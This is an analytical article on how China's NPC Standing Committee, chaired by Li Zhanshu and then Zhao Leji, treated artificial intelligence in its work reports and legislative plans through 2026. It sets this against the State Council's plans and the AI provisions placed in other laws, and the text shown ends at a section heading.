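# Artificial intelligence legislation under Li Zhanshu and Zhao Leji, chairmen of China's NPC Standing Committee

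## What the chairman does and how a law gets onto the agenda

The National People's Congress (NPC) is China's national legislature. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full for about a week each March. A smaller permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee, meets through the rest of the year and passes most of the country's laws. Li Zhanshu chaired the Standing Committee from 2018 to 2023, and Zhao Leji has chaired it since. Over those years artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular item in the legislature's reports and plans, but as of early December 2026 China has no single national law covering AI as a whole. It is easy to read too much into the official wording on AI legislation without knowing who writes these documents and what each heading in them commits the legislature to.

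The NPC chooses a new Standing Committee every five years. Deputies elected Li chairman of the 13th NPC's Standing Committee on 17 March 2018, according to Xinhua's *Li Zhanshu elected chairman of NPC Standing Committee* (2018). Li was then a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, a separate body whose handful of members lead the Chinese Communist Party. Zhao succeeded Li on 10 March 2023, and Caixin's *China Elects New Head of Legislature* (2023) described Zhao as the Party's No. 3 official. The 14th NPC's term, and Zhao's with it, runs to 2028.

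### What the chairman controls

Under the NPC's Organic Law (National People's Congress, 2021), the chairman presides over the Standing Committee's meetings and directs its work. The chairman also recommends who should run its working bodies, including the Legislative Affairs Commission, which is its permanent legal staff. The Standing Committee must report on its work to the full NPC at every session, and the chairman delivers the report.

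The chairman shares control of the agenda with the vice-chairpersons and the secretary-general. Together they form the Council of Chairpersons, which had sixteen members after the 2018 election. The Council adopts the legislative plans, drafts the agenda of each Standing Committee meeting and decides whether a bill goes to a vote.

The Council's power to keep a bill off the agenda depends on who submits it. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows bills from the Council itself, the State Council (China's cabinet), the Central Military Commission, the top court, the top prosecutor's office, the anti-corruption commission and the NPC's own special committees. If the Council sees major problems in a bill from one of these bodies, it may advise the sponsor to rework it first. Ten or more members of the Standing Committee may also submit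 a bill together, but the Council may decline to schedule it, provided it reports or explains the refusal. Thirty or more deputies may likewise submit a bill at the March session, where a presidium decides whether to take it up.

Even the Council's agenda is formally a draft that a plenary meeting must approve under the *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022). The rules also require the Standing Committee to act collectively. The chairman may personally propose postponing a vote, but a joint group meeting or a plenary meeting must agree.

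A bill on the agenda generally goes through readings at three meetings. Two are enough if there is broad agreement, and one is enough in an emergency, or if most sides agree on a bill that is narrow or amends an existing law. A bill passes if a majority of all members vote for it. After a meeting has discussed a bill, the Standing Committee publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council decides otherwise. So if a comprehensive AI law were under review, there would normally be a public draft.

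### What the chairman does not control

The Legislation Law places all legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party. Five-year legislative plans need the approval of the Party's central leadership, according to NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. The annual plan for 2026 requires the legislature to report major legislative matters to the Party's Central Committee. Xinhua's *Top legislator stresses CPC leadership* (2018) reports that Li emphasized the Party's leadership at the first meeting he chaired. Both Li and Zhao held seats on the Politburo Standing Committee when the NPC elected them, so they were themselves part of the Party's top leadership. But the Party does not publish its leaders' debates about bills, so the chairman's own part in these decisions is not publicly known.

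Most drafting also happens elsewhere. The five-year plan of September 2023 names a submitting or lead drafting body for each of the 79 bills in its top category. The State Council has that role for 48 of them, one jointly with the Central Military Commission, and the Council of Chairpersons has it for 12. The State Council gives the work to ministries. Its legislative plan for 2018, *国务院2018年立法工作计划* (2018), assigned the foreign investment bill to the commerce ministry and the state planning commission, and carried a notice that the Party's Central Committee had agreed to the whole plan. The Legislation Law has an exception that might matter for AI, which allows an NPC special committee or the Standing Committee's staff to organise the drafting of a law that is "comprehensive or fundamental".

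The State Council and the Standing Committee have separate annual legislative plans. The law requires the State Council to coordinate its plan with the Standing Committee's, but including a bill in the first does not put it in the second.

### The yearly cycle

The Council of Chairpersons settles each year's legislative plan at two meetings about four months apart, one before the NPC's March session and one after. Zhao presided over the first meeting for 2026 on 24 December 2025, where the Council adopted the year's key tasks and legislative plan "in principle" (CGTN, 2025).

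On 9 March 2026 Zhao delivered the NPC Standing Committee's (2026) work report, which reviewed 2025 and outlined the coming year's bills. Deputies approved it by 2,757 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The Council met again on 20 April, with Zhao presiding, and adopted the final plan, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules standing committee session for late April* (2026). The plan was published on 11 May, the same day as the State Council's, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026).

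The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), gives both Council dates in its heading. Its text also shows the revision. Three bills at the top of the list, including the Ecological and Environmental Code, are marked "already passed" because the full NPC had enacted them in March. Earlier plans followed the same pattern: the 2019 plan, under Li, went through the Council on 14 December 2018 and 12 April 2019, and the 2025 plan on 13 December 2024 and 18 April 2025.

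For two months each spring, the work report is the best public guide to a plan that the Council has provisionally adopted but not released, and it is a good one. Changhao (2025), in *March 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, counted 34 bills in that year's report and warned that a few might end up in the plan's lowest tier, but none did. All 34 are among the 37 bills that the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) scheduled for review. The other three are a law the NPC had just passed and revisions of the bidding and central bank laws.

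### What each tier commits the legislature to

The annual plan sorts its projects by how far along they are, and the five-year plan by how ready they are for submission.

| Plan and tier | Contents | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 plan: continuing review | 15 bills, three of them already passed | The Standing Committee has begun reviewing the bill and expects to go on this year |
| 2026 plan: first review | 19 bills | The Standing Committee expects to take up the bill this year |
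| 2026 plan: preparatory projects (预备审议项目) | 22 named bills and four subject areas | The bodies concerned are to research and draft without delay; review depends on circumstances |
| Five-year plan: Category I | 79 bills | Conditions are fairly ripe; submission should come within the term |
| Five-year plan: Category II | 51 bills | Work should proceed now; submission comes when conditions are ripe |
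| Five-year plan: Category III | About a dozen subject areas | More study first; review is possible if the study finds conditions ripe |

The five-year plan is not binding. Zhao called it "aspirational and guiding in nature", in remarks translated by NPC Observer (2023). The two previous NPCs reviewed on average about 75% of their Category I projects and 25% of those in Category II, according to the same analysis, and reviewed projects do not always pass.

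Some bills also fall behind the schedule in the annual plans. Of the 23 bills that the 2025 plan listed for first review, the 2026 plan listed five for first review again and moved a sixth, a revision of the State Compensation Law, down to the preparatory tier.

Some translators call preparatory projects "backup projects", and Changhao explains that they most likely will not come up for review that year. Named bills, though, often move from this tier to review in a later year. Of the 22 preparatory bills named in the 2025 plan, the 2026 plan lists four for continuing review, seven for first review and ten as still preparatory. The unnamed subject areas, including AI, did not advance.

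The remaining bill, a revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law, is missing from every tier of the 2026 plan. Yet on 20 April, at the meeting that adopted the plan, the Council put it on the agenda for a first review later that month. The plan allows this because a paragraph after the first-review list lets the legislature take up unlisted bills that carry out Party decisions in certain fields, including defence modernisation. The five-year plan has a similar paragraph at the end of Category I. A bill's absence from the lists is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the legislature did not plan to review it that year.

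### Bills, subjects and research

A named bill has a title and usually a body responsible for drafting it, and someone has decided that the result should be a statute. One example is the Telecommunications Law in the 2026 preparatory tier. Another was the "Artificial Intelligence Law" in the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), a list of the projects in that year's cabinet plan.

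An entry is looser when it gives only a subject area and doesn't name a law. The 2026 plan lists "legislative projects" in fields such as the fiscal and tax system or online violence, without specifying whether they will be new laws, amendments or something else. "Healthy development of artificial intelligence" is one such entry.

Legislative research (立法研究), the study of whether and how to legislate, is looser still and commits nobody to a text or a date. The March 2025 work report promised more of this research on AI and several other emerging sectors, in a sentence separate from the 34 bills. The preparatory tier is more demanding because the bodies concerned are instructed to draft as well as do research.

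The legislature can also regulate some aspect of AI by adding an article to another law, such as one on cybersecurity or road traffic. Such an article may have real force, but it is not a comprehensive AI law. The plan lists the project under that other law's title, so a search of the plans for "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

### Who answers for the handover years

A new chairman takes office partway through the yearly cycle, so the outgoing chairmen gave the 2018 and 2023 reports. The outgoing Standing Committee serves until the new NPC elects its successor, and its chairman delivers a final report at that session. Li's predecessor, Zhang Dejiang, gave the March 2018 report on the work of the 12th NPC's Standing Committee, as CGTN's *Top legislator delivers report on work of NPC Standing Committee* shows. It closed with proposals for the rest of that year. Li gave the five reports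 from 2019 to 2023. He delivered the last on 7 March 2023, three days before Zhao's election, and it set out tasks for the year ahead, when Li would no longer be chairman. Zhao's reports begin in March 2024.

The Council approved the 2018 plan on 17 April 2018, at a meeting chaired by Li and reported in Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules bi-monthly session* (2018). The plans for 2019 to 2022 went through both stages while Li was chairman.

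The 2023 plan was drawn up under both chairmen. Li presided when the outgoing Council met on 9 December 2022, according to Xinhua's *China's legislature schedules session for late December* (2022). The Council adopted the plan in principle at that meeting, with 35 bills for review. The National People's Congress' *NPC Standing Committee draws up legislative plans* (2023) explained that staff would revise the plan after the March session and send it to the incoming Council for approval. Zhao's Council finalised it on 14 April, and the Standing Committee released it on 29 May, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). Plans from 2024 on were drawn up entirely under Zhao.

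The current five-year legislative plan came out on 7 September 2023, six months into Zhao's term, and counts as a document of his Standing Committee. The Legislative Affairs Commission had started work on it by February of that year, when Li was still in office.

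## What the chairmen's work reports said about AI

Zhao Leji promised more research on AI legislation in his work reports of March 2025 and March 2026. Zhao's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2024) did not mention AI, and neither did Li Zhanshu's reports of the same title (2022, 2023), the last two of his term.

Li gave three earlier reports, in March 2019, May 2020 and March 2021. Press summaries of these reports leave out most of the text, so they could have omitted a mention of AI.

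| Report | Does AI appear? | What the chairman promised | Fields named beside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 2019, 2020 and 2021 | Uncertain: press summaries are too short to establish a silence | – | – |
| Li, 8 March 2022 | No | – | – |
| Li, 7 March 2023 | No | – | – |
| Zhao, 8 March 2024 | No | – | – |
| Zhao, March 2025 | Yes, under coming tasks | To "intensify research on legislation" | Digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, low-altitude economy, aerospace |
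| Zhao, 9 March 2026 | Yes, under coming tasks; also under foreign exchanges and in an annex | To "strengthen legislative research" | "Other sectors", without naming them |

### Li's reports

AI legislation was a public topic at the NPC from the start of Li's term. It came up at an NPC news conference on 4 March 2019, four days before Li's first report. According to China Daily's *Highlights of news conference of NPC session* (2019), AI legislation was a priority and would encourage the technology while keeping its use "safe and controllable".

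CGTN's *Top legislator highlights China's key legislative work for 2019* (2019) lists the bills that Li went on to highlight, including the Civil Code, an amendment to the Criminal Law, and laws on health care, export control and real estate tax. By the end of the term, Li's only progress to report on the real estate tax was a decision that let the State Council run trials of it. Even a bill that the chairman names in a work report can stall for four years, and a promise of research is a weaker commitment than naming a bill.

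Li did not mention AI in his 2022 report. He reviewed a year in which the Standing Committee had passed 17 laws, including the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. He also announced 40 bills for the year ahead and named most of them. The closest topic to AI was the digital economy, which he listed under oversight. The State Council was to report to the Standing Committee on how the sector was developing, as one of 32 oversight projects for the year. Such a report lets legislators question ministries about policy, but it does not start a bill.

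Li's 2023 report covered the whole five-year term, in which the Standing Committee had written 47 new laws. Several dealt with digital technology, and Li grouped them by the problem each addressed. Li placed the Data Security Law and the Cryptography Law under national security, the E-Commerce Law under the market economy, and the Personal Information Protection Law under issues of public concern. Li also listed revisions of the patent, copyright and scientific progress laws under science and technology. AI does not appear in any of these groups, either as an achievement or as a gap to fill.

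The absence of an AI law from the 2023 report's coming tasks is less significant. Li was about to leave office, and he named almost no individual bills for the following year, instead asking the next Standing Committee to draw up its own five-year plan. He probably wouldn't have mentioned an AI law even if one had been close.

### Zhao's silence in 2024

The same omission is more revealing a year later, because Zhao listed 38 coming bills, from an environmental code to a tariff law. Only a revision of the Cybersecurity Law has an obvious link to AI, and Zhao did not suggest that it would cover AI. He also presented the new five-year legislative plan and gave the number of projects in its top two categories. He gave neither a number nor a list of fields for the third category, which holds subjects that need further study.

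The omission means only that the Standing Committee had not yet presented AI legislation to the deputies as one of its tasks. By then the State Council had already put an AI Law in its own plan for 2023.

### The promise of research in 2025 and 2026

Zhao first mentioned AI in a work report in March 2025. He promised to "intensify research on legislation" in six fields: AI, the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft) and aerospace. None of the 34 bills in the report was an AI law.

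The 2026 report follows the same pattern. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) named 32 bills for the year, sorted by purpose: the market economy, finance, agriculture, public wellbeing, justice, anti-corruption and the environment. The Standing Committee will "formulate" thirteen new laws and "revise" nineteen existing ones. AI comes after all of them, in a closing paragraph of miscellaneous tasks, next to a promise to publicise newly passed laws. There, the Standing Committee will "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors", rather than "formulate" or "revise" a law.

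The change from "intensify" to "strengthen" is weak evidence of a shift in emphasis, because the Chinese verb in the 2026 sentence, 加强, can be translated either way. The shorter list of fields is more interesting. AI was the first of six fields in 2025 and the only one Zhao named in 2026. AI may have become more important than the other five, or the drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. Autonomous driving may be addressed separately, since the 32 bills include a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. The point that matters most for an AI law did not change, as Zhao promised more research after a year of promised research.

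The English and Chinese texts of the 2026 sentence also differ. In English, Zhao then promised to "push forward lawmaking efforts" that foster "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology. The Chinese text, Zhao's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会工作报告* (2026), has no such clause. Its full sentence on AI is 加强人工智能等领域立法研究, "strengthen legislative research in fields such as artificial intelligence".

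Both versions are drafts issued for the session, and the Chinese one carries a notice that the version published by Xinhua after the vote takes precedence. Deputies approved the report on 12 March and the full text was released three days later, according to Xinhua's *China releases full text of NPC Standing Committee work report* (2026). The extra clause in the English draft, even if accurate, concerns advanced technology in general and does not promise a bill on AI, though it could easily be read to mean that lawmaking on AI had begun.

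### AI elsewhere in the 2026 report

In October 2025, shortly before Zhao spoke, the Standing Committee passed a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that included a clause on AI. Zhao described the revision as strengthening legal accountability, data security and the protection of personal information, but did not mention the AI clause. The work reports are therefore not a complete record of what the legislature has done. A summary of a year with 24 adopted items gives each law only a sentence or two, so it can easily omit a single clause.

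In his account of the year's diplomacy, Zhao listed AI among the topics of international dialogues that the NPC had joined, along with youth, demographics, climate change, the polar regions and cybersecurity. The Chinese side used these dialogues to share its practices. The passage does not concern a domestic AI law.

The word "research" can also mislead, because the English text uses it for two different activities. One is the legislative research (立法研究) that Zhao promised on AI. The other is the research project (专题调研), a form of oversight in which legislators study how a policy or law is working and then write a report. Zhao named seven subjects for such projects in 2026:

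- ethnic unity
- the rights of overseas Chinese
- high-standard cropland
- bad assets at state-owned banks
- the national water network
- emergency rescue teams
- the entry and daily life of people from outside the mainland

AI is not among them, and it does not appear in the titles of the eleven projects completed the previous year, which Zhao listed in an annex to the Chinese text. One of those projects, a broad study for the country's next five-year development plan, produced 26 separate reports, some of which may have dealt with AI.

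The promised legislative research on AI may still have taken place, since legislative staff can do that work without a formal project. But a formal project is something outsiders can track, and it can come shortly before a bill. In 2025, one of the eleven projects covered legislation on overseas Chinese affairs, and a law protecting the rights of overseas Chinese was then among the 32 bills for 2026. The report contains no comparable record for AI.

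### Proposals from deputies

The report mentions an "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name only once, in a separate annex on the work of deputies. The annex covers the 269 proposals (议案) from the March 2025 session that went to the NPC's special committees. Deputies submit these bills jointly, and all but one concerned legislation. The annex sorts the successful proposals by how far work on their subject had progressed.

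| Status of the legislative project | Proposals | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Committee had passed it | 19 | 13 |
| Under review by the Standing Committee | 30 | 14 |
| In a five-year or annual legislative plan | 121 | 50 |

That leaves 98 proposals on legislation outside all three groups. Five proposals called for an AI law, some under the titles "AI management law" or "AI norms law", and they are in the last row of the annex's table. Only four of the 50 projects in that row had more proposals, and a revision of the Lawyers Law had the same number. Three proposals to amend the Cybersecurity Law are in the first row because the Standing Committee had passed that amendment.

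The annex names neither the plan nor the tier. The annual plan in force when the committees reviewed these proposals listed AI only as a subject area in its lowest tier, without naming a law. The annex therefore seems to count a proposal as "in the plans" if a plan covers its subject, even when the deputies had asked for a specific statute and the plan did not list one. Read alone, the annex would suggest that an AI law was on the legislature's schedule.

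Deputies can also make suggestions (建议), which ask a government body or another institution to act and need not concern legislation. The Council of Chairpersons picked 23 groups of them for priority handling in 2025. One group of ten suggestions called for an "AI plus manufacturing" campaign to strengthen advanced industry. The industry ministry led the response, and the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee supervised it. Zhao presented AI here as a way to improve factories, and he did not describe a danger from AI or propose a rule to deal with one anywhere in the 2026 report.

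### Lectures on AI

The Standing Committee, which also arranges lectures for its members, was interested in AI long before Zhao's 2025 report. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision and pattern recognition, gave the seventh lecture of the term to Li's Standing Committee, on the innovative development and social impact of AI. DigiChina, a translation project at the American think tank New America, published the text in English that November in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018).

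Legislators heard an expert lecture on AI in the first year of Li's chairmanship, but the report that closed the term did not mention it. Li counted 32 lectures over the five years and gave only two examples of their topics, Xi Jinping's thinking on the rule of law and on diplomacy. Zhao counted nine lectures in the 2024 report and six in the 2026 report, without giving their subjects. A work report's omission of AI is therefore poor evidence that the Standing Committee was ignoring it. A lecture also does not show what the chairman thought, since it presents the lecturer's views.

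### Whose words the reports are

Much the same caution applies to the reports. The chairman reads them aloud, but he speaks "on behalf of" the Standing Committee and in the first person plural. Several people or bodies work on the text before and after the speech.

The process starts with the Council of Chairpersons, which adopts a legislative plan and a list of work priorities for the year. The Council considered the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2019年度工作要点* (2019) at the same two meetings as that year's legislative plan.

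The Standing Committee then discusses the draft report. Its members discussed the 2021 draft in groups on 27 February, and Li joined one group, according to Xinhua's *Chinese lawmakers deliberate NPC Standing Committee work report* (2021). Li delivered the report on 8 March, and deputies approved it three days later. Xinhua's *China releases work report of top legislature* (2021) announced the release of the full text on 14 March.

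Because so many people had to agree on the text of each report, it is good evidence of what the Standing Committee was willing to promise in public. From 2025 the committee told nearly 3,000 deputies that it was studying AI legislation, but in neither year did it tell them that a bill was coming. The reports don't show whether Zhao himself wanted a law sooner, or wanted one at all.

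## Whether the legislative plans listed an AI law

The State Council included a draft AI Law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. The Standing Committee does not appear to have ever named one in its plans. As far as is known, it first listed AI among the projects to be drafted in 2024, as a subject area without a title. The wording was still the same in 2026.

| Standing Committee plan | Named AI bill? | What the plan contains on AI |
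|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan, September 2018 | None in published highlights | Uncertain |
| 2018 | None in published highlights | Uncertain |
| 2019 | No | Nothing |
| 2020 | No | Research on legal questions, in a passage on legislative theory |
| 2021 | No | "Legislative work" on several new technologies, in a general passage |
| 2022 | Unlikely | Uncertain |
| 2023 | No | Uncertain outside the lists of bills |
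| Five-year plan, September 2023 | No | "Healthy development" of AI, in a paragraph on unlisted bills |
| 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | "Healthy development" of AI, as a subject area in the preparatory tier |

### Li's term

Li's Standing Committee released its five-year legislative plan in September 2018. The plan had 69 bills in the top category, 47 in the second, and a few untitled subjects for possible legislation in the third, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar* (2018). USITO's *NPC Releases Five-Year Legislation Plan*, a summary by a trade group for American technology companies in China, highlights eight bills in the top category. They include the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law, but no AI law. The summary is selective, so it doesn't show whether AI was among the subjects in the third category.

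The annual plans are better evidence, because the Standing Committee draws them up partly to carry out the five-year plan. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 plans list no AI bill in any tier.

The evidence for 2018 and 2022 is indirect. The 2018 plan had 12 bills for further review and 14 for first review. USITO's *NPC Releases 2018 Legislative Work Plan* (2018) highlights the E-Commerce Law and a patent revision among them. Li's work report named most of the 40 bills planned for 2022, and none of those he named was on AI. It is unlikely that an AI bill was scheduled for review in 2022, but the preparatory tier could have had an untitled entry on AI in either year.

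China Daily's summary of a news conference on 4 March 2019 by Zhang Yesui, the spokesman for that month's NPC session, called AI legislation a priority. But the Standing Committee's 2019 plan, which the Council of Chairpersons finalised five weeks later, does not mention AI at all, so AI legislation was at most a priority for study that spring. The plan lists 10 bills for continuing review, 26 for first review and 16 named preparatory bills, followed by several pages on legislative theory, publicity and staff training.

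AI had no entry comparable to those for the two data laws at any stage. Both data laws were in the top category of the five-year plan in 2018 and on the first-review lists for 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they were under continuing review, with April as the target month, and the Standing Committee passed them that year.

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2020年度立法工作计划* (2020) mentions AI in a paragraph on legislative theory near the end. Staff were to "attach importance" (重视) to research on legal questions in new fields such as AI, blockchain and gene editing, with help from research institutes and think tanks. The same paragraph uses the firmer verb "strengthen" for research on public health emergencies and on resisting other countries' "long-arm jurisdiction".

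A year later the wording on AI was also firmer. In its *全国人大常委会2021年度立法工作计划* (2021), the Standing Committee promised to strengthen "legislative work" (立法工作) on the digital economy, internet finance, AI, big data and cloud computing. It made this promise in a passage on filling gaps in the law, and gave no title, drafting body or date. That year's preparatory tier also included laws on cybercrime and the protection of the Yellow River, which had no formal titles yet. The drafters could have listed AI there in the same way, but they mentioned it only in the general text.

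AI was in the legislature's plans about five years before Zhao mentioned it in a work report. But the known mentions under Li were all statements of interest, and none assigned anyone to write a law.

### Zhao's first plans

The 2023 plan, begun under Li and finished under Zhao, scheduled 17 bills left over from the previous term and 18 new ones. NPC Observer found one "truly novel" project among the new bills, the Patriotic Education Law. It also listed ten new laws from the plan's preparatory tier, including a Telecommunications Law and a Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, but no AI law.

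The five-year plan that Zhao's Standing Committee published in September 2023 did not list an AI law, although the State Council had already announced that it was working on one. The plan's 130 named bills, which NPC Observer translated in full, include a Digital Economy Promotion Law and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law, but none has AI in its title. The plan's third category lists data ownership and internet governance but not AI.

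The plan mentions AI once, in the paragraph at the end of Category I that allows for unlisted bills carrying out Party decisions. One aim of these bills is to "advance scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence", and the Standing Committee will schedule them "at the appropriate time". The clause's position makes it easy to mistake for a Category I listing. It would allow an AI law to be considered before 2028 without a change to the plan, but only if the Party's leadership wanted one, and it doesn't assign anyone to draft a bill.

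The following spring, the NPC Standing Committee included AI in the preparatory tier of its *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024). After 22 named bills, it listed four subjects for research: a comprehensive law on finance, the fiscal and tax system, cyber governance, and the healthy development of AI. The tier's usual instruction to investigate and draft also applied to these subjects, although NPC Observer (2024) separated them from the tier's "titled projects".

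The 2025 and 2026 plans again list AI last in the tier, in the same words (人工智能健康发展). The drafters removed the verb "research" (研究), which had introduced the untitled subjects in 2024, but kept the instruction to investigate and draft. The entry now sounds slightly more like a project and less like a topic, though the change may be only a matter of style.

The neighbouring entry, "cyber governance", was narrowed to "governing illegal online conduct" in 2025 and to "governing online violence" in 2026. Someone had evidently been working out what a law on that subject should cover. The entry on AI has changed less and has not become more specific in the same way.

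### What it takes to leave the preparatory tier

Zhao's March 2026 work report makes it possible to check how much a place in this tier is worth. Of the 22 bills named in the preparatory tier of the 2025 plan, the Standing Committee had reviewed six by then:

- the State-Owned Assets Law
- the Medical Security Law
- the Law on Antarctic Activities and Environmental Protection
- the National Fire and Rescue Personnel Law
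- a revision of the Trademark Law
- a revision of the Certified Public Accountants Law

The six bills make up 27% of a group that the Standing Committee had not scheduled for review that year, though none of them had passed. The 2026 plan still lists two of them, on fire and rescue personnel and on accountants, for first review, probably because the Council had provisionally adopted the plan in December, before those two were reviewed.

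AI could not have been a seventh, because there was no AI bill to review. A subject listed without a title first has to become a named bill, which can happen quickly. In 2024 the comprehensive law on finance was in the same sentence as AI, and by 2025 it was on the Standing Committee's first-review list as the Finance Law. The cabinet's 2025 plan assigned the drafting to the central bank and three other financial regulators. The bill was on the first-review list again in 2026, so even a named bill with assigned drafters can take longer than planned.

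Other bills listed by title have hardly advanced. The Telecommunications Law was in the preparatory tier in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and again every year from 2023 to 2026.

The Antarctic law advanced less regularly. It was a preparatory project in 2019 and on the first-review list in 2021, but it was not among the 130 bills in the 2023 five-year plan. It returned as a preparatory project in 2025 and was under review by March 2026. An AI law could therefore still be reviewed during Zhao's term, even though it is not in the five-year plan.

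### The State Council's own plans

The cabinet has given AI legislation more prominence than the legislature has, but its position has changed more often.

| Year | State Council plan | Standing Committee plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Preparing to submit a draft AI Law | No AI bill |
| 2024 | Preparing to submit a draft AI Law | AI as a subject for research and drafting |
| 2025 | No AI bill; a sentence on advancing legislative work | AI as a subject for research and drafting |
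| 2026 | "Accelerate" comprehensive legislation on AI | AI as a subject for research and drafting |

The 2023 entry followed the rapid spread of ChatGPT. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) correctly described the entry as preparing a draft for review. The State Council separates bills it intends to submit during the year from those it is only preparing to submit, and the AI Law was in the second group.

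Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, made the same claim about 2024. Both reports mistakenly presented preparation as a promise to submit the draft. The Global Times headline also implied that the legislature had agreed to take up the bill, but the Standing Committee's own 2023 plan, published ten days earlier, did not include an AI law.

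Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, noted that the cabinet listed the draft again in 2024, still as a preparatory project. One would expect a repeat listing if the draft was not ready.

China's personal information law was a precedent for a long delay. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a government office asked scholars to work on such a law in the early 2000s. They produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

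The State Council's 2025 legislative plan, *国务院2025年度立法工作计划* (2025), no longer listed the AI Law. It listed 16 bills to submit and 25 more that the State Council was preparing to submit, none of them on AI. The plan mentioned AI legislation in only one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture: 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work for the healthy development of artificial intelligence".

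This was a weaker commitment than a named draft law, but it did not end the work. The State Council also told its departments to keep studying projects that were not in the plan. The published text is marked as abridged, so the omission is strong evidence, though not quite proof, that the State Council had no AI bill in its plan.

The language became more ambitious in the State Council's 2026 plan. The State Council would "accelerate" comprehensive legislation (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI and speed up laws and rules on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply chains and the main uses of AI. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) quotes this plan alongside the Standing Committee's. *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, gives the same account in English.

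The cabinet listed the comprehensive legislation alongside these narrower measures, so it probably had a general AI law in mind. But it did not bring back the title it had used in 2023 and 2024.

### How the cabinet can "accelerate" what the legislature is still researching

Officials from two cabinet ministries spoke about AI legislation in 2026, in increasingly confident terms.

On 12 March, three days after Zhao's report, Justice Minister He Rong said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). He Rong promised regulations on airspace management within the year but gave no date for AI legislation. On 27 May, Vice-Minister Wu Zeng spoke of accelerating the "research and advancement" (加快研究推进) of comprehensive AI legislation, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (2026).

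In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the cabinet's economic planning body, called for a faster legislative process for an AI law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Its spokesman, Jiang Yi, did not use the word "research" when he made the call. Jiang also spoke of monitoring risks and dealing with AI's effects on the economy and jobs.

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the commission's department for innovation and high technology, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. This legislation would form the main framework of China's AI rules, alongside separate measures on data, computing power, algorithms and the main uses of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified national AI law.

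These promises are compatible with the Standing Committee's plan because the two bodies were describing different stages of the work. Government departments research a bill, write it and settle their disagreements. The Ministry of Justice coordinates them and examines the draft. The State Council can speed up this work before the Standing Committee has a bill to schedule. Until it has one, the legislature can only continue its own research and urge others to draft.

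The contrast is also weaker in Chinese than in English summaries, because the Standing Committee's instruction to investigate and draft "without delay" (抓紧) is a call for speed too. "Accelerate" does not set a deadline. The State Council had no AI bill in its published list in 2025, so it could work much faster in 2026 and still have nothing ready to submit.

Wang's phrase "foundational, comprehensive" is close to "comprehensive or fundamental", the Legislation Law's term for bills that the NPC's own committees or staff may draft. The wording might mean that drafting will move from the ministries to the legislature, but officials often use such adjectives loosely, and Caixin's report does not name a drafting body.

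The State Council called for AI legislation to be accelerated, but the Standing Committee had not set a date for any review. Their plans for 2026 were especially easy to confuse because they came out together and Xinhua covered them in a single story. A reader who combined them could conclude that the legislature had scheduled a comprehensive AI law.

The Standing Committee could next list an AI bill in its 2027 plan, though the full list will probably not be public until spring.

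## What the Standing Committee did instead of passing an AI law

Between 2021 and 2026 the Standing Committee regulated parts of AI through laws on other subjects. Under Li, it passed two data laws that limit how companies can use personal data and make automated decisions. Under Zhao, it added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, began reviewing a chapter on autonomous vehicles and ratified a treaty founding an international AI organisation.

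| Measure | Status | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | Passed June 2021, under Li | Sets security duties for handling data, including data used in AI |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Passed August 2021, under Li | Restricts automated decisions about individuals |
| Science and Technology Progress Law, revised | Passed December 2021, under Li | Requires ethics review of research, including AI research |
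| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | Passed October 2025, under Zhao | Commits the state to support and supervise AI |
| Road Traffic Safety Law, draft revision | First review August 2026, under Zhao | Would set duties for makers and importers of autonomous vehicles |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | Ratified November 2026, under Zhao | Approves China's part in an international body |

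### The laws of 2021

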